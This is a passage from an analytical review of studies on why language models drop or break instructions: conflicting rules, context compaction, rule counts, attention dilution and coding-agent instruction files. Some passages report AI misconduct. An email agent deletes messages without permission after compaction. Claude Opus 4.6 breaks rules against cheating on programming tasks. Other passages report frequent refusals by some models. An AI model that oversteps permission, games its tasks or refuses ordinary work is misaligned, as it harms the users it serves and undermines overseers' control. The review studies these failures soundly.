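| List animals in the right order: 33% (65%) | Avoid the letter "r", which all their names contain: 7% (47%) |
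| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before: 62% (86%) | Never use the same word twice: 2% (47%) |

Vasileva draws several rules of thumb from these results. One is that models follow rules to include something concrete over rules to avoid something abstract. Another is that they follow prohibitions over requirements, which conflicts with the first. For the last two clashes, she suggests that models keep the rule that took more planning. A simpler explanation fits all five rows, which is that models keep whichever rule is easier for them to follow on its own. The evidence is thin, though, because the last two rows rest on only three prompts each.

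If this explanation is right, a clash is easy to mistake for a shortage of capacity, since a model that can't keep track of every rule would also be likely to drop the harder ones. Removing unrelated rules should help if the problem is capacity, but not if it is a clash. Vasileva put a clash between required words and a forbidden letter among two, four or six compatible rules. However many compatible rules there were, the models kept the required words 82 to 89 per cent of the time and avoided the letter 0 to 4 per cent of the time.

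Position also matters when rules contradict each other. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took requests with several constraints and added another that contradicted one of them, either before or after it. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, were more likely to follow whichever of the two came later. An operator who adds a correction to the end of a prompt without deleting the old rule may therefore get the desired behaviour most of the time, with occasional failures that are hard to explain. All the contradictions were within a user's request, so the effect could differ in a system prompt.

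Models seldom point out contradictions, even though they can detect them. When a request contained one or two contradictions, GPT-4o answered without comment 97.5 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it pointed out the conflict only 45 per cent of the time. When He and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for conflicts before answering, it asked for clarification on 96 per cent of the requests that had one, but also on 40 per cent of those that had none. An operator could ask a model to look for clashes in a system prompt, but would have to check each reported clash by hand.

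### Why one study finds interference and another finds independence

Anand and Chattaraj found that rules interfere with each other, whereas Vasileva found that failures are nearly independent. Much of the difference comes from how they chose their rules. Vasileva filtered out impossible combinations. For example, the filter kept JSON apart from rules about sentences, because the checking program can't count sentences in a JSON object. More than half of the impossible pairs in the unscreened benchmark involved JSON. The filter therefore removed many of the pairs that would have shown the strongest interference.

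The two studies also measured different things. Suppose a model always outputs JSON when asked to, and so always leaves out the "Summary:" line. Compared with the single-rule baselines, this is complete interference, since the model would have included the line without the JSON rule. But Vasileva measured whether replies that break one rule are more likely to break the other. Here every reply keeps the JSON rule and breaks the summary rule, so there is no variation to compare, and the measure can't detect the conflict. Rules can therefore interfere strongly even when their failures look independent.

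Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, concluded that conflict between rules was part of the problem, even though they had screened their rules for it. They call a pair of rules a hard conflict if no reply can keep both, and a soft conflict if keeping both is difficult but possible, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. They gave each of 538 questions ten rules with no known hard conflicts, then deleted rules at random to make shorter sets. Llama 3.3 70B kept 88 per cent of the rules when there were two and 66 per cent when there were ten.

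To measure soft conflict, they gave the model each pair of rules separately and recorded how often it broke at least one of them. They combined the results into a score for each prompt:

conflict score = sum of the failures for every ordered pair of rules ÷ number of rules

The average score rose from 0.24 with two rules to 2.03 with ten, and Elder and colleagues take this as a sign that conflict helps explain the falling pass rate. However, the score would rise even if the rules conflicted no more than before, because each added rule creates more pairs. Counting A with B and B with A separately gives one ordered pair per rule when there are two rules, and nine per rule when there are ten. Dividing the scores by these numbers gives 0.24 and 0.23, so the average pair was no harder in the longer prompts.

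The score also does not account for how hard each rule is on its own. If a model follows each of two unrelated rules 88 per cent of the time, it will break at least one of them in 1 − 0.88², or about 23 per cent, of its replies, which is almost exactly the average score per pair. (The paper describes the failures as counts of replies, but with scores this low they are presumably shares.) Most of what the score measures may therefore be ordinary difficulty. Difficult rules could also explain, without any conflict, why prompts with higher scores had lower pass rates, with a correlation of −0.79 at two rules and −0.37 at ten.

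Some pairs of rules conflict. When Elder and colleagues turned off the screening, the average score for ten rules rose by 18 per cent. Anand and Chattaraj's comparison with single-rule baselines is a better way to find conflicting pairs.

### Rules lost when software summarises the conversation

A model's context window is the most text it can process at once. When a conversation approaches this limit, the software around the model often replaces the older part with a summary, a step called *compaction*. If the summary leaves out a rule, the rule is no longer in the model's input.

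Compaction usually keeps the system prompt. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which the software gives the model the system prompt again along with the summary. Pellwick's eight rules would survive this. Compaction can lose rules that appear only in the conversation, such as a customer's request not to be telephoned or rules that an operator puts in an opening message. To check whether a rule was still in view, an operator can save the exact text sent to the model before the failed reply and search it for the rule.

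In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, when sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the rule.

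The rule remained in 25 of the 100 summaries. Unauthorised deletions followed 28 of the 75 summaries without the rule (37 per cent) and 2 of the 25 with it (8 per cent). These weren't 100 independent trials, since they came from 20 starting points with five follow-up messages each. Wang and colleagues also tested the cause directly by repeating the rule in the first message after compaction, which cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The number didn't return to zero, perhaps because a summary could also misstate the task. One summary gave the task as deleting promotional emails, when the user had only asked for suggestions.

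Summaries often leave out rules. Wang and colleagues found that an average of only 17 per cent of users' constraints survived summarising, across several methods and three kinds of long conversation. Salle and colleagues studied newer models on long programming tasks whose opening message contained three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the summarising prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

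Summaries also lose some kinds of rule more often than others. In 44 real coding sessions, they lost 6 per cent of users' requirements about what to build, but 36 per cent of instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of limits on what to change. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can often tell what it was building by rereading its files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation.

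It is less clear how often these losses lead to broken rules. In the coding sessions, half of the lost constraints never became relevant again. Of those that did, the agents broke 7 out of 24 (29 per cent), compared with 26 out of 137 (19 per cent) of the constraints that the summaries had kept. If losing a constraint made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 28 per cent of the time, so it could easily be chance. In the programming tasks, agents broke a rule after 0.6 per cent of the cases where a summary had left it out and 0.3 per cent of the cases where a summary had kept it, a difference that could also be chance.

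Wang and colleagues probably saw a larger effect because their follow-up message pushed the agent to take the forbidden action. In ordinary work, an agent may have no reason to break the rule it has lost. The agents in the coding sessions complied with 17 of the 24 lost constraints that came up again, perhaps because they would have behaved that way anyway.

Keeping a rule in view does not guarantee that a model will follow it, either. On two of the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules against cheating in 12 runs. In 10 of those runs, it broke them before the first summary, while the original instructions were still in its context.

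## Does the number of rules explain the drops?

In the simplest version of the capacity explanation, a model can hold a fixed number of rules and drops the rest. A model that can hold six would keep all six rules in a six-rule prompt, six out of eight (75 per cent) in an eight-rule prompt, and six out of twelve (50 per cent) in a twelve-rule prompt. Its per-rule pass rate would fall as rules were added, but the number of rules it kept would never go down.

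Vasileva's results in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* allow a check on this. Multiplying a model's per-rule pass rate by the number of rules in the prompt gives the average number of rules it kept. Five of the 15 models show the range:

| Model | Kept out of 4 | Kept out of 8 | Kept out of 10 | Kept out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
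| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Only GPT-5.5 roughly fits the simple idea that a model can keep a fixed number of rules, levelling off at between six and seven. Llama 3.1 405B was still keeping more rules as the number given reached twelve. Claude Opus 4.6 kept fewer rules when given twelve than when given eight. A fixed limit can't explain that, since at worst the model should have failed to keep the extra four. Some of these declines probably come from responses that failed as a whole, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's frequent refusals.

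Vasileva also ran two tests that bear on whether models lose track of rules or can't carry them out. In one, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had to write a plan before answering. Each added rule reduced the average pass rate by about 5 per cent with or without the plan. In the other, the models got their own answers back to check and revise. We might expect a model that had merely forgotten a rule to catch it at this point, but the all-rules pass rate didn't rise for Opus 4.7 and rose by only 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, compared with 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of the three. This is some evidence against forgetting, at least in the stronger models, although a model that can't keep track of ten rules while writing may not be able to while checking either.

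A larger output limit helped DeepSeek V4 Pro even without a plan. The model first failed more than half of its prompts at five rules instead of three. The smaller output limit therefore explained part of what had looked like a limit on how many rules the model could follow.

### Five thousand keywords and seven mixed rules

Models follow many more rules in tests where all the rules are of one easy kind. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, which asks for a business report that includes every word on a list, exactly as given. Each word counts as one rule, and the lists range from 10 to 500 words. Of the 20 models tested in mid-2025, the best included 68 per cent of the words when the list had 500.

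The models declined in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to at least 150 required words and then fell. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped early and levelled off at a low rate. When models had many words to include, most errors were words left out entirely. With 500 required words, Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 words for every one it replaced with a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability".

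Because the rules were so alike, Jaroslawicz and colleagues could also test whether a rule's position in the list mattered. They divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. The ratio was close to 1 for short lists and peaked at 150 to 200 words, where models made clearly more errors on the later words. Above 300 words, it fell back to between 1 and 1.5 for most models. The result for short lists fits Vasileva's finding that position made almost no difference among twelve rules or fewer. Most operators' lists are too short for this bias to matter much.

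These scores are now out of date. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in 2026 and published the results as *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. It first reran three of the original models and got similar curves, within about 10 points at 500 words. The newer models scored perfectly at 500, so Arize built a vocabulary of 10,000 words to test longer lists. GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro omitted nearly half at 2,000.

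Some of the failures were also easier to notice. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway through a very long report and explained that it couldn't finish. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words, but beyond that it used its whole output limit on reasoning and produced little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some lists, apparently because words like "anthrax" and "cyanide" set off a safety filter, so Arize removed such words and retried. This is a vendor's experiment, and GPT-5.5's results rest on only 92 calls, but the improvement since 2025 is too large for these limitations to explain.

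GPT-5.5 could therefore include about 4,950 of 5,000 words, yet in Vasileva's test it followed all seven mixed rules less than half the time. Part of the contrast arises because Arize reports a per-rule pass rate, while Vasileva's result is an all-rules pass rate. A report that includes 99 per cent of 5,000 words still misses 50, so GPT-5.5 would have scored close to zero on Arize's test by the all-rules measure.

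Even by per-rule pass rate, GPT-5.5 did worse with twelve mixed rules than with thousands of keywords. Its rate was 83.8 per cent with seven mixed rules and 53.0 per cent with twelve.

The kind of rule must matter a great deal. A required word only has to appear once, anywhere in the report, and the report can grow to make room for it. A model could work through the list a few words at a time instead of dealing with 5,000 rules at once. A rule such as "never use the same word twice" applies to every word the model writes, so it affects how the model can follow all the other rules.

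The two tests count rules differently. In Vasileva's test, an instruction to include "solar", "carbon" and "wind" is one rule, but in IFScale it would be three. Someone could write Arize's whole list as a single rule, "include all of the following words", without making the task any easier. Likewise, an operator who merges four rules into one long sentence has a shorter list but hasn't given the model less to do.

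### Capacity in a controlled test

Kutomanov used word-replacement rules, such as changing "lake" to "stone". These rules are all alike and don't affect each other, so their number is a more meaningful measure of load. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, could apply 37 or 38 of them while getting 95 per cent of the replacements right. This estimate is based on 642,430 replacements in 2,958 requests.

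Even under these conditions, capacity varied. It fell to 18 or 19 rules when every word in the text needed replacing, which left the model no words to copy. The model, the type of rule and the 95 per cent standard were unchanged. Capacity also depends on the standard, so an operator who needs 99 per cent accuracy will get a lower figure than one who needs only 90.

Better evidence that the number of items matters in itself comes from an experiment by Wang and Sun, which Kutomanov describes. A model reads a stream of changing values and then has to give the latest value of each item. With the length of the text held constant, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100 per cent with two items to below 5 per cent with 46. This rules out length as the only cause, but remembering values is a different task from following rules.

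Vasileva points out that her models' limit of five or six rules is close to psychologists' estimates of human short-term memory, though she doesn't claim the mechanism is the same. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because with a different choice of rules the limit could have been in the dozens or the thousands.

### Rules that apply to the same text

Most of these tests put the rules in the user's message. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, compared this with putting them in the system prompt, where an operator would. Five models had to write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules were always there: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a set first word, a set closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. This is the all-rules pass rate:

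| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some of this decline occurs because more rules give the model more chances to break one. If breaches were independent and the added rules were as hard as the first ten, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 93.8 per cent with ten rules would fall to about 77 per cent with 40 and 60 per cent with 80. The actual rates were 23.8 per cent and zero, so the model must also have followed individual rules less reliably.

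Eliav reports that the pass rate also reaches its floor by 80 rules when only the five permanent rules are counted. Since those five didn't change, their failures must come from the growing list around them. But the cause could be crowding, because dozens of required words take up space in a short essay and may push it outside its word-count range. If the model broke the word-count rule every time, the all-rules pass rate would be zero however well it followed the others.

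Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had no consistent effect. With 160 rules, it raised the per-rule pass rate by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. So results for rules in user messages may apply to operator rules in general, but not reliably for a particular model.

The layout of the list mattered even less for four of the five models, which did about equally well whether the rules were in plain lines, markdown, a table or continuous prose. With 80 rules, the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had a per-rule pass rate 10.7 points lower for prose and 15 points lower for a table than for plain lines. Many of its failed replies contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's own check of the rules.

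If crowding is the problem, rules should interfere less when they apply to different parts of the text. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LIFT* by asking for documents with several sections, each with its own rules. One section might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. They measured how much a section's score changed when its own number of rules stayed the same and other sections gained rules in up to three steps.

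The extra rules had little effect on frontier models. A section's score fell by an average of 0.4 per cent per step for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, and by 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.5, compared with 5.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano, a small model. A general limit on the number of rules a model can follow should have affected every section, so the small drops are good evidence against such a limit in the strongest models, at least for the numbers of rules tested. Small models may still have one.

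The same models did much worse when every rule applied to the whole document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 with section rules and 0.71 with whole-document rules, even though the whole-document prompts had far fewer rules. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only prompts with ten rules or fewer, all but one of the models still scored lower on the whole-document version. GPT-5.5 scored almost the same with a maximum of six whole-document rules (0.71) as with a maximum of ten (0.72).

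There are two reasons for caution. The whole-document prompts gave the rules in running prose, while the section prompts used bullet points. Eliav's results suggest this difference is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap, since most models in that study handled prose about as well as plain lines. Goldstein and colleagues also didn't check each set of rules for contradictions, so some whole-document prompts may have been impossible to satisfy.

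### Other work in the same reply

A model may also drop a rule because it has many other things to do in the same reply. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B writing requests with one formatting rule, such as using only capital letters. The models kept the rule 86 to 89 per cent of the time. When the prompt also included five maths problems, the rate fell to between 67 and 72 per cent. The number of rules hadn't changed, so it can't be a complete measure of load.

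Compliance fell much more for some rules than for others. Adding one maths problem reduced compliance with rules about how to end the answer by 50 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 for each of the other two models. Compliance with bans on particular words didn't fall at all, and compliance with a ban on commas fell only for DeepSeek-V3.1, by 11 points. Mittal compares this to human memory for things to do later. A model has a chance to apply a comma ban at every word, but it has to retain the instruction to add a closing phrase until it has finished writing about something else. There were only six prompts for each type of rule, so the exact figures mean little.

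The failures suggest another explanation. Mittal read all 187 replies in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a rule it had kept without that task. In 169 of them, the problem was broadly that the model had applied the rule to only part of the reply. One prompt asked for a rap about Alexander the Great, told the model to finish the song with "Peace!" and write nothing after it, and then asked for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary below it, which the checking program recorded as a failure.

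The model had no obvious alternative except to put the summary first. In another case, the task was to list three dog names as bullet points and then solve a maths problem. The model listed three names but also set out its calculation in bullets, so the program counted seven bullets instead of three. The model may therefore have done badly on rules about endings partly because the second task came last. It may have kept following word bans because the answer to a maths problem is unlikely to contain the banned word anyway.

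Some failures were less excusable. DeepSeek-V3.1 was told not to use commas in its response. It avoided them when rewriting a sentence but then used two in the maths answer.

Mittal also tried a version of the prompt that put the rule under a heading in capitals and ended with a reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. But this version left out the original writing task, so the model had one task instead of two. The improvement could have come from the emphasis, the smaller number of tasks or the rule now clearly applying to the whole reply.

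In a smaller experiment, Mittal varied the number of rules and the number of maths problems together. With five rules, o4-mini followed all of them 55 per cent of the time without maths and 32.5 per cent with three problems. For Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 95 and 75 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed at 65 per cent. Each figure comes from about 20 replies. This suggests that a Pellwick customer who asks about a refund, a delivery date and a spare part in one message may get a reply that breaks more rules than three separate replies would.

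### How many rules, and which ones

The number of rules is a useful guide to how often a model will break at least one of them. According to Kutomanov, Harada and colleagues could predict the all-rules pass rate to within about 10 per cent from the number of rules alone, even for combinations they hadn't used to fit the formula. However, the rules always came from the same small set, and a formula fitted to keyword rules would be useless for rules about paragraph counts.

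Small error rates also add up in conversations. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations with several constraints. Tasks in one group averaged 6.8 requirements, and the models met all of them in 53.0 to 76.5 per cent of tasks. If failures were independent, the models would have met each requirement about 91 to 96 per cent of the time. In the other group, where a program could check the constraints, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all of them in only 48.4 per cent of tasks. Those constraints required precise control of form, such as putting a keyword at an exact position, which *ComplexIF* identifies as difficult even without combining constraints.

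The number of rules can't explain which ones a model drops. Each of Pellwick's eight rules shares the prompt with seven others, yet the model kept the opening sentence and the offer of further help while using banned bullets and failing to ask for the order number. The *LIFT* results suggest that models are more likely to break rules that cover the whole reply, which might help explain the bullets but not the missing request for the order number. That rule should have been among the easiest to keep, because one short sentence anywhere in the reply would have satisfied it.

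## Does distance from the rule explain the drops?

A model might follow all of Pellwick's rules in its first reply and break some of them forty messages later, even though the list hasn't grown. According to the attention form of the capacity explanation, the cause is attention dilution, in which each new message leaves less of the model's attention for the rules at the start.

Suppose a rule is 50 tokens long. If the model spread its attention evenly, the rule would receive 5 per cent of it in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.25 per cent in a text of 20,000. But a rule that scores higher than the rest of the text can make up for this:

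rule's share of attention = 50 × e^s ÷ (50 × e^s + n − 50)

Suppose the rule is a single token and all the other tokens have the same attention score. To keep 5 per cent of the attention in a text of 20,000 tokens, the rule must score about 7 higher than the others (e^s ≈ 1,053, where s is the difference in score). A transformer can produce a difference of that size, so the arithmetic doesn't settle whether distance makes models drop rules.

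### Drift in older chatbots

The idea goes back to an experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, they replaced the incoming message with a test question and used a program to check whether the reply still followed the prompt. In the 200 conversations they ran, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its prompt as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could pick up only from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted too, though both models are now long out of date.

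Li and colleagues then looked at attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. They tracked how much attention went to the system prompt from one head, which is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer of a transformer. The share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one reply and the next. If attention were spread evenly, the share would fall steadily with every new token. They attribute the pattern to the model's own words resembling what is already in the text, while the other speaker's messages bring in new material. They note that the measurement shows only that drift and falling attention occur together.

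The researchers then raised the prompt's share of attention directly, by replacing a share π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4 per cent becomes 20 per cent. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its prompts better after this change, but its score on a general knowledge test fell as the boost got stronger. The improvement is weaker evidence for dilution than it seems, because extra attention to a prompt might make a model follow it more closely whatever caused the drift.

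### How quickly a prompt's trace fades

Xiang tested the idea more directly on small open models: Pythia with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. The main measurements used versions that had not been through chat training.

Xiang's measure was the difference that remained between a model's internal states when the same passage followed two different prompts. Its size, t tokens after the prompt, roughly followed a power law:

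difference ∝ t^(−α)

If α were 1, the difference would halve each time the distance doubled, as a prompt's share of evenly spread attention eventually does. In the trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. If α is 0.6, the difference after 1,024 tokens is about 8 per cent of the difference after 16.

To find out whether dilution caused the fading, Xiang cancelled it in Pythia-160m by adding a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens:

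bonus = log(length of the text so far ÷ length of the prompt)

If attention were otherwise even, this bonus would keep the prompt's share at about half, however long the text became. With it, α in the last layer measured fell from 0.65 to 0.25. When Xiang gave the same bonus to the opening of the passage instead of the prompt, α fell only to 0.53. Dilution therefore seems to cause much of the fading in this model. The bonus also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 16 per cent.

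A fading trace matters to an operator only if the model also stops following instructions. Xiang gave chat versions of the two Qwen models the system prompt "answer only in French" and had them write 2,048-token answers. A half-strength bonus raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31 to 94 per cent for the smaller model. The larger model started at 84 per cent and rose to between 94 and 100.

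The gain was smaller in conversation. Over eight turns with a user who wrote in English, the larger model stayed in French throughout 78 per cent of the conversations without a bonus, and 84 or 91 per cent with one, depending on how strong the bonus was. With only 32 conversations per setting, the difference could be due to chance. In the long single answers, the bonus also led the larger model to write about the instruction itself more often. The share of answers that did this in their second half rose from 19 per cent to between 56 and 69 per cent, although much of this text was filler, because Xiang had forced the answers to a fixed length.

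A constant bonus to the instruction's attention worked about as well as one of the same average size that grew with the text. If growing dilution had caused the lapses, the growing bonus should have worked better. The experiment shows that extra attention to an instruction can help small models follow it, but it doesn't show that distance makes them stop.

### Why attention is hard to read

Xiang warns against using the amount of attention a rule receives to predict whether the model will follow it. Trained models often direct a lot of attention to the first token or to punctuation, which carries little information about the prompt's content. Information from the prompt can also reach a new word indirectly, through the tokens in between. A prompt can therefore receive a lot of attention and have little influence, or the reverse.

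The warning applies to *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026), which studied nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Attention to the prompt was near zero throughout with a 1,446-token context but much higher with a 192-token one. The paper combines falling attention with two other signals into an index that predicts repetitive and degraded text very well. But one of those signals is how predictable the model's next word has become, which is closely tied to repetition, so the index's success is weak evidence about whether low attention makes a model drop a rule.

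Attention can be informative if the experimenter chooses the heads carefully. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* describes a test in which five models, with up to about 3 billion parameters each, had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text. For each model, the experimenter picked the eight heads that attended most to the statement when it stood alone. The attention these heads gave the statement in the longer text explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in how much confidence the model lost in the right answer, while the length of the text explained only 2 to 8 per cent.

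The content of the surrounding text mattered far more than its length. Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code at least 96 per cent of the time when the statement was surrounded by 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. When the filler consisted of similar statements, some of which gave a different code for the river, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent in texts of 8,000 tokens or more. These conflicting codes caused most of the drop in accuracy. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models were right at least 97 per cent of the time when there was no conflicting code, but only 25 to 52 per cent when there was at least one.

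Xiang found that the trace of a prompt fades within about a thousand tokens in models of this size, yet here one of them could pick out a fact from 32,000 tokens. This is probably because the question about the river indicates which fact to find. Pellwick's customers don't ask about rule 2, so the model gets no similar cue for that formatting rule.

This also explains why a model can recite a rule while breaking it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) argues that a model may still be able to state a constraint that no longer controls what it writes. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) reports this in conversations where models had to develop ideas within set constraints. Gemini Flash-Lite could state the constraints almost perfectly after every turn, but when the prompts put pressure on it, the share of conversations in which it broke them rose from 42 per cent at the first turn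 to 79 per cent at the second and 87 per cent at the fifth. Most of the rise came between the first two turns, which looks more like a response to the pressure than a slow loss of attention. With neutral prompts there was no such jump, and for GPT-5.4 the share never went above 21 per cent.

Long conversations often add rules as well as distance. In *SEQUOR* (2026), models followed constraints less well as conversations went on, and accuracy dropped noticeably at the turns where new constraints were added. When new constraints replaced the old ones, models tended to recover their initial performance. Conversation length alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, but the cause could still be the distance to the old rules, the growing number of rules, or both.

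### One rule in 1,650 coding sessions

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports a much larger test on newer models. Coding agents usually read a file of standing instructions at the start of a session, which works much like a system prompt. McMillan put one simple rule in this file that required every function the agent wrote or changed to begin with the comment "// @tracked". A function is a named block of code that does one job. A program checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the file, the agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so every comment in the other sessions was a response to the rule.

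McMillan varied four features of the instructions. These are the results for Sonnet 4.6:

| What varied | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of the file: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Line on which the rule stood, out of 250: 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of instruction files: one, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
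| Contradicting instruction in a second file: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these features had a detectable effect, and neither did the three combinations of them that McMillan tested. For file length and the contradicting instruction, there is positive evidence that the effect is absent or negligible. McMillan's Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. For the rule's position and the number of files, the study did not detect an effect but could have missed one of up to about 6 percentage points. A slight advantage for early rules, like the one Jaroslawicz and colleagues found in long keyword lists, therefore remains possible.

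These results are reassuring about long instruction files, but they are a weak test of distance. The agent also reads existing code and writes its own during a session, so moving the rule by 248 lines probably barely changes its distance from the twentieth function.

The clearest pattern was that the odds of including the comment fell by about 5.6 per cent with each further function the agent wrote in a session. At that rate, an agent that started with a 75 per cent chance of including the comment would be down to about 63 per cent after ten more functions. The odds also fell in sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 (by 2.9 per cent per function) and in sessions where Sonnet 4.6 worked on a second, larger project (by 6.6 per cent). McMillan also tested Opus 4.7, but on a different version of Claude Code, so its results can't be compared directly.

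This looks like the effect of distance, but McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, and the decline wasn't steady. In sessions with at least one omission, the first omission typically came at the fourth function, and the agents still included the comment 55 per cent of the time after that. The decline also depended on the task. The odds fell by 17 per cent per function when the agents built an analytics dashboard and by 4.5 per cent per function when they reorganised a sidebar. There was no overall trend when they added a login system.

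The type of file mattered as well. In the dashboard task, compliance fell in component files, which hold reusable parts of a page. In these files, the agents included the comment in 98 per cent of the first three functions but only 14 per cent of functions 16 to 23. Compliance stayed high throughout in the files that set out whole pages and layouts. If distance alone explained the drop, compliance should have fallen in those files too.

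McMillan leaves the cause open. The agents may write different kinds of functions later in a session, or copy their own earlier omissions. Forgetting the rule can't fully explain the omissions, because in sessions where an agent explicitly mentioned the rule, it still left the comment out of 28 per cent of functions.

### Does a new request push out an old rule?

A later request might displace an earlier rule even when the two are close together. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) collects public accounts from people who build software with AI. Two reported that a constraint they had set disappeared when the model rewrote a file for another reason.

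Sato tried to reproduce this with Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5. Each model wrote a small shopping-cart program, and Sato then told it to store all amounts of money as whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents. Next, Sato made an unrelated request, for a way to list the three most expensive items, and finally asked for the whole program. The money rule still held in all 15 trials that allowed a clear verdict, including seven in which the model had rewritten the entire program to answer the unrelated request. In a further experiment, Sato instead asked for the program to be reorganised, and the rule held in all eight usable trials.

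So one new request doesn't usually displace an old rule, though 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true loss rate of up to 18 per cent. The programs were only 40 to 100 lines long, and the rule was two messages old when Sato checked it. The models also had a reminder of the rule that Pellwick's model often lacks. Once the program stored prices in cents, they could see the rule applied in the code and comply just by continuing in the same way.

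### Why neighbouring rules fare differently

Pellwick's first two rules are next to each other, so they are almost equally far from any reply, and dilution should weaken them by about the same factor. Xiang's measurements also suggest this. In the last layer measured in Pythia-160m, the trace of a one-word change faded at almost the same rate as the trace of an entirely different sentence (exponents of 0.69 and 0.70), although differences between paraphrases lasted somewhat longer.

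Yet compliance can differ widely between rules in the same prompt. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) covers 12 models in conversations of up to 25 turns. Between turns 5 and 16, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73 to 33 per cent, while it followed a rule to include an incident number every time. Compliance with prohibitions fell faster than compliance with requirements in three of the four models with separate figures for each rule. The exception was Gemma 4 31B, which followed nearly all its rules throughout.

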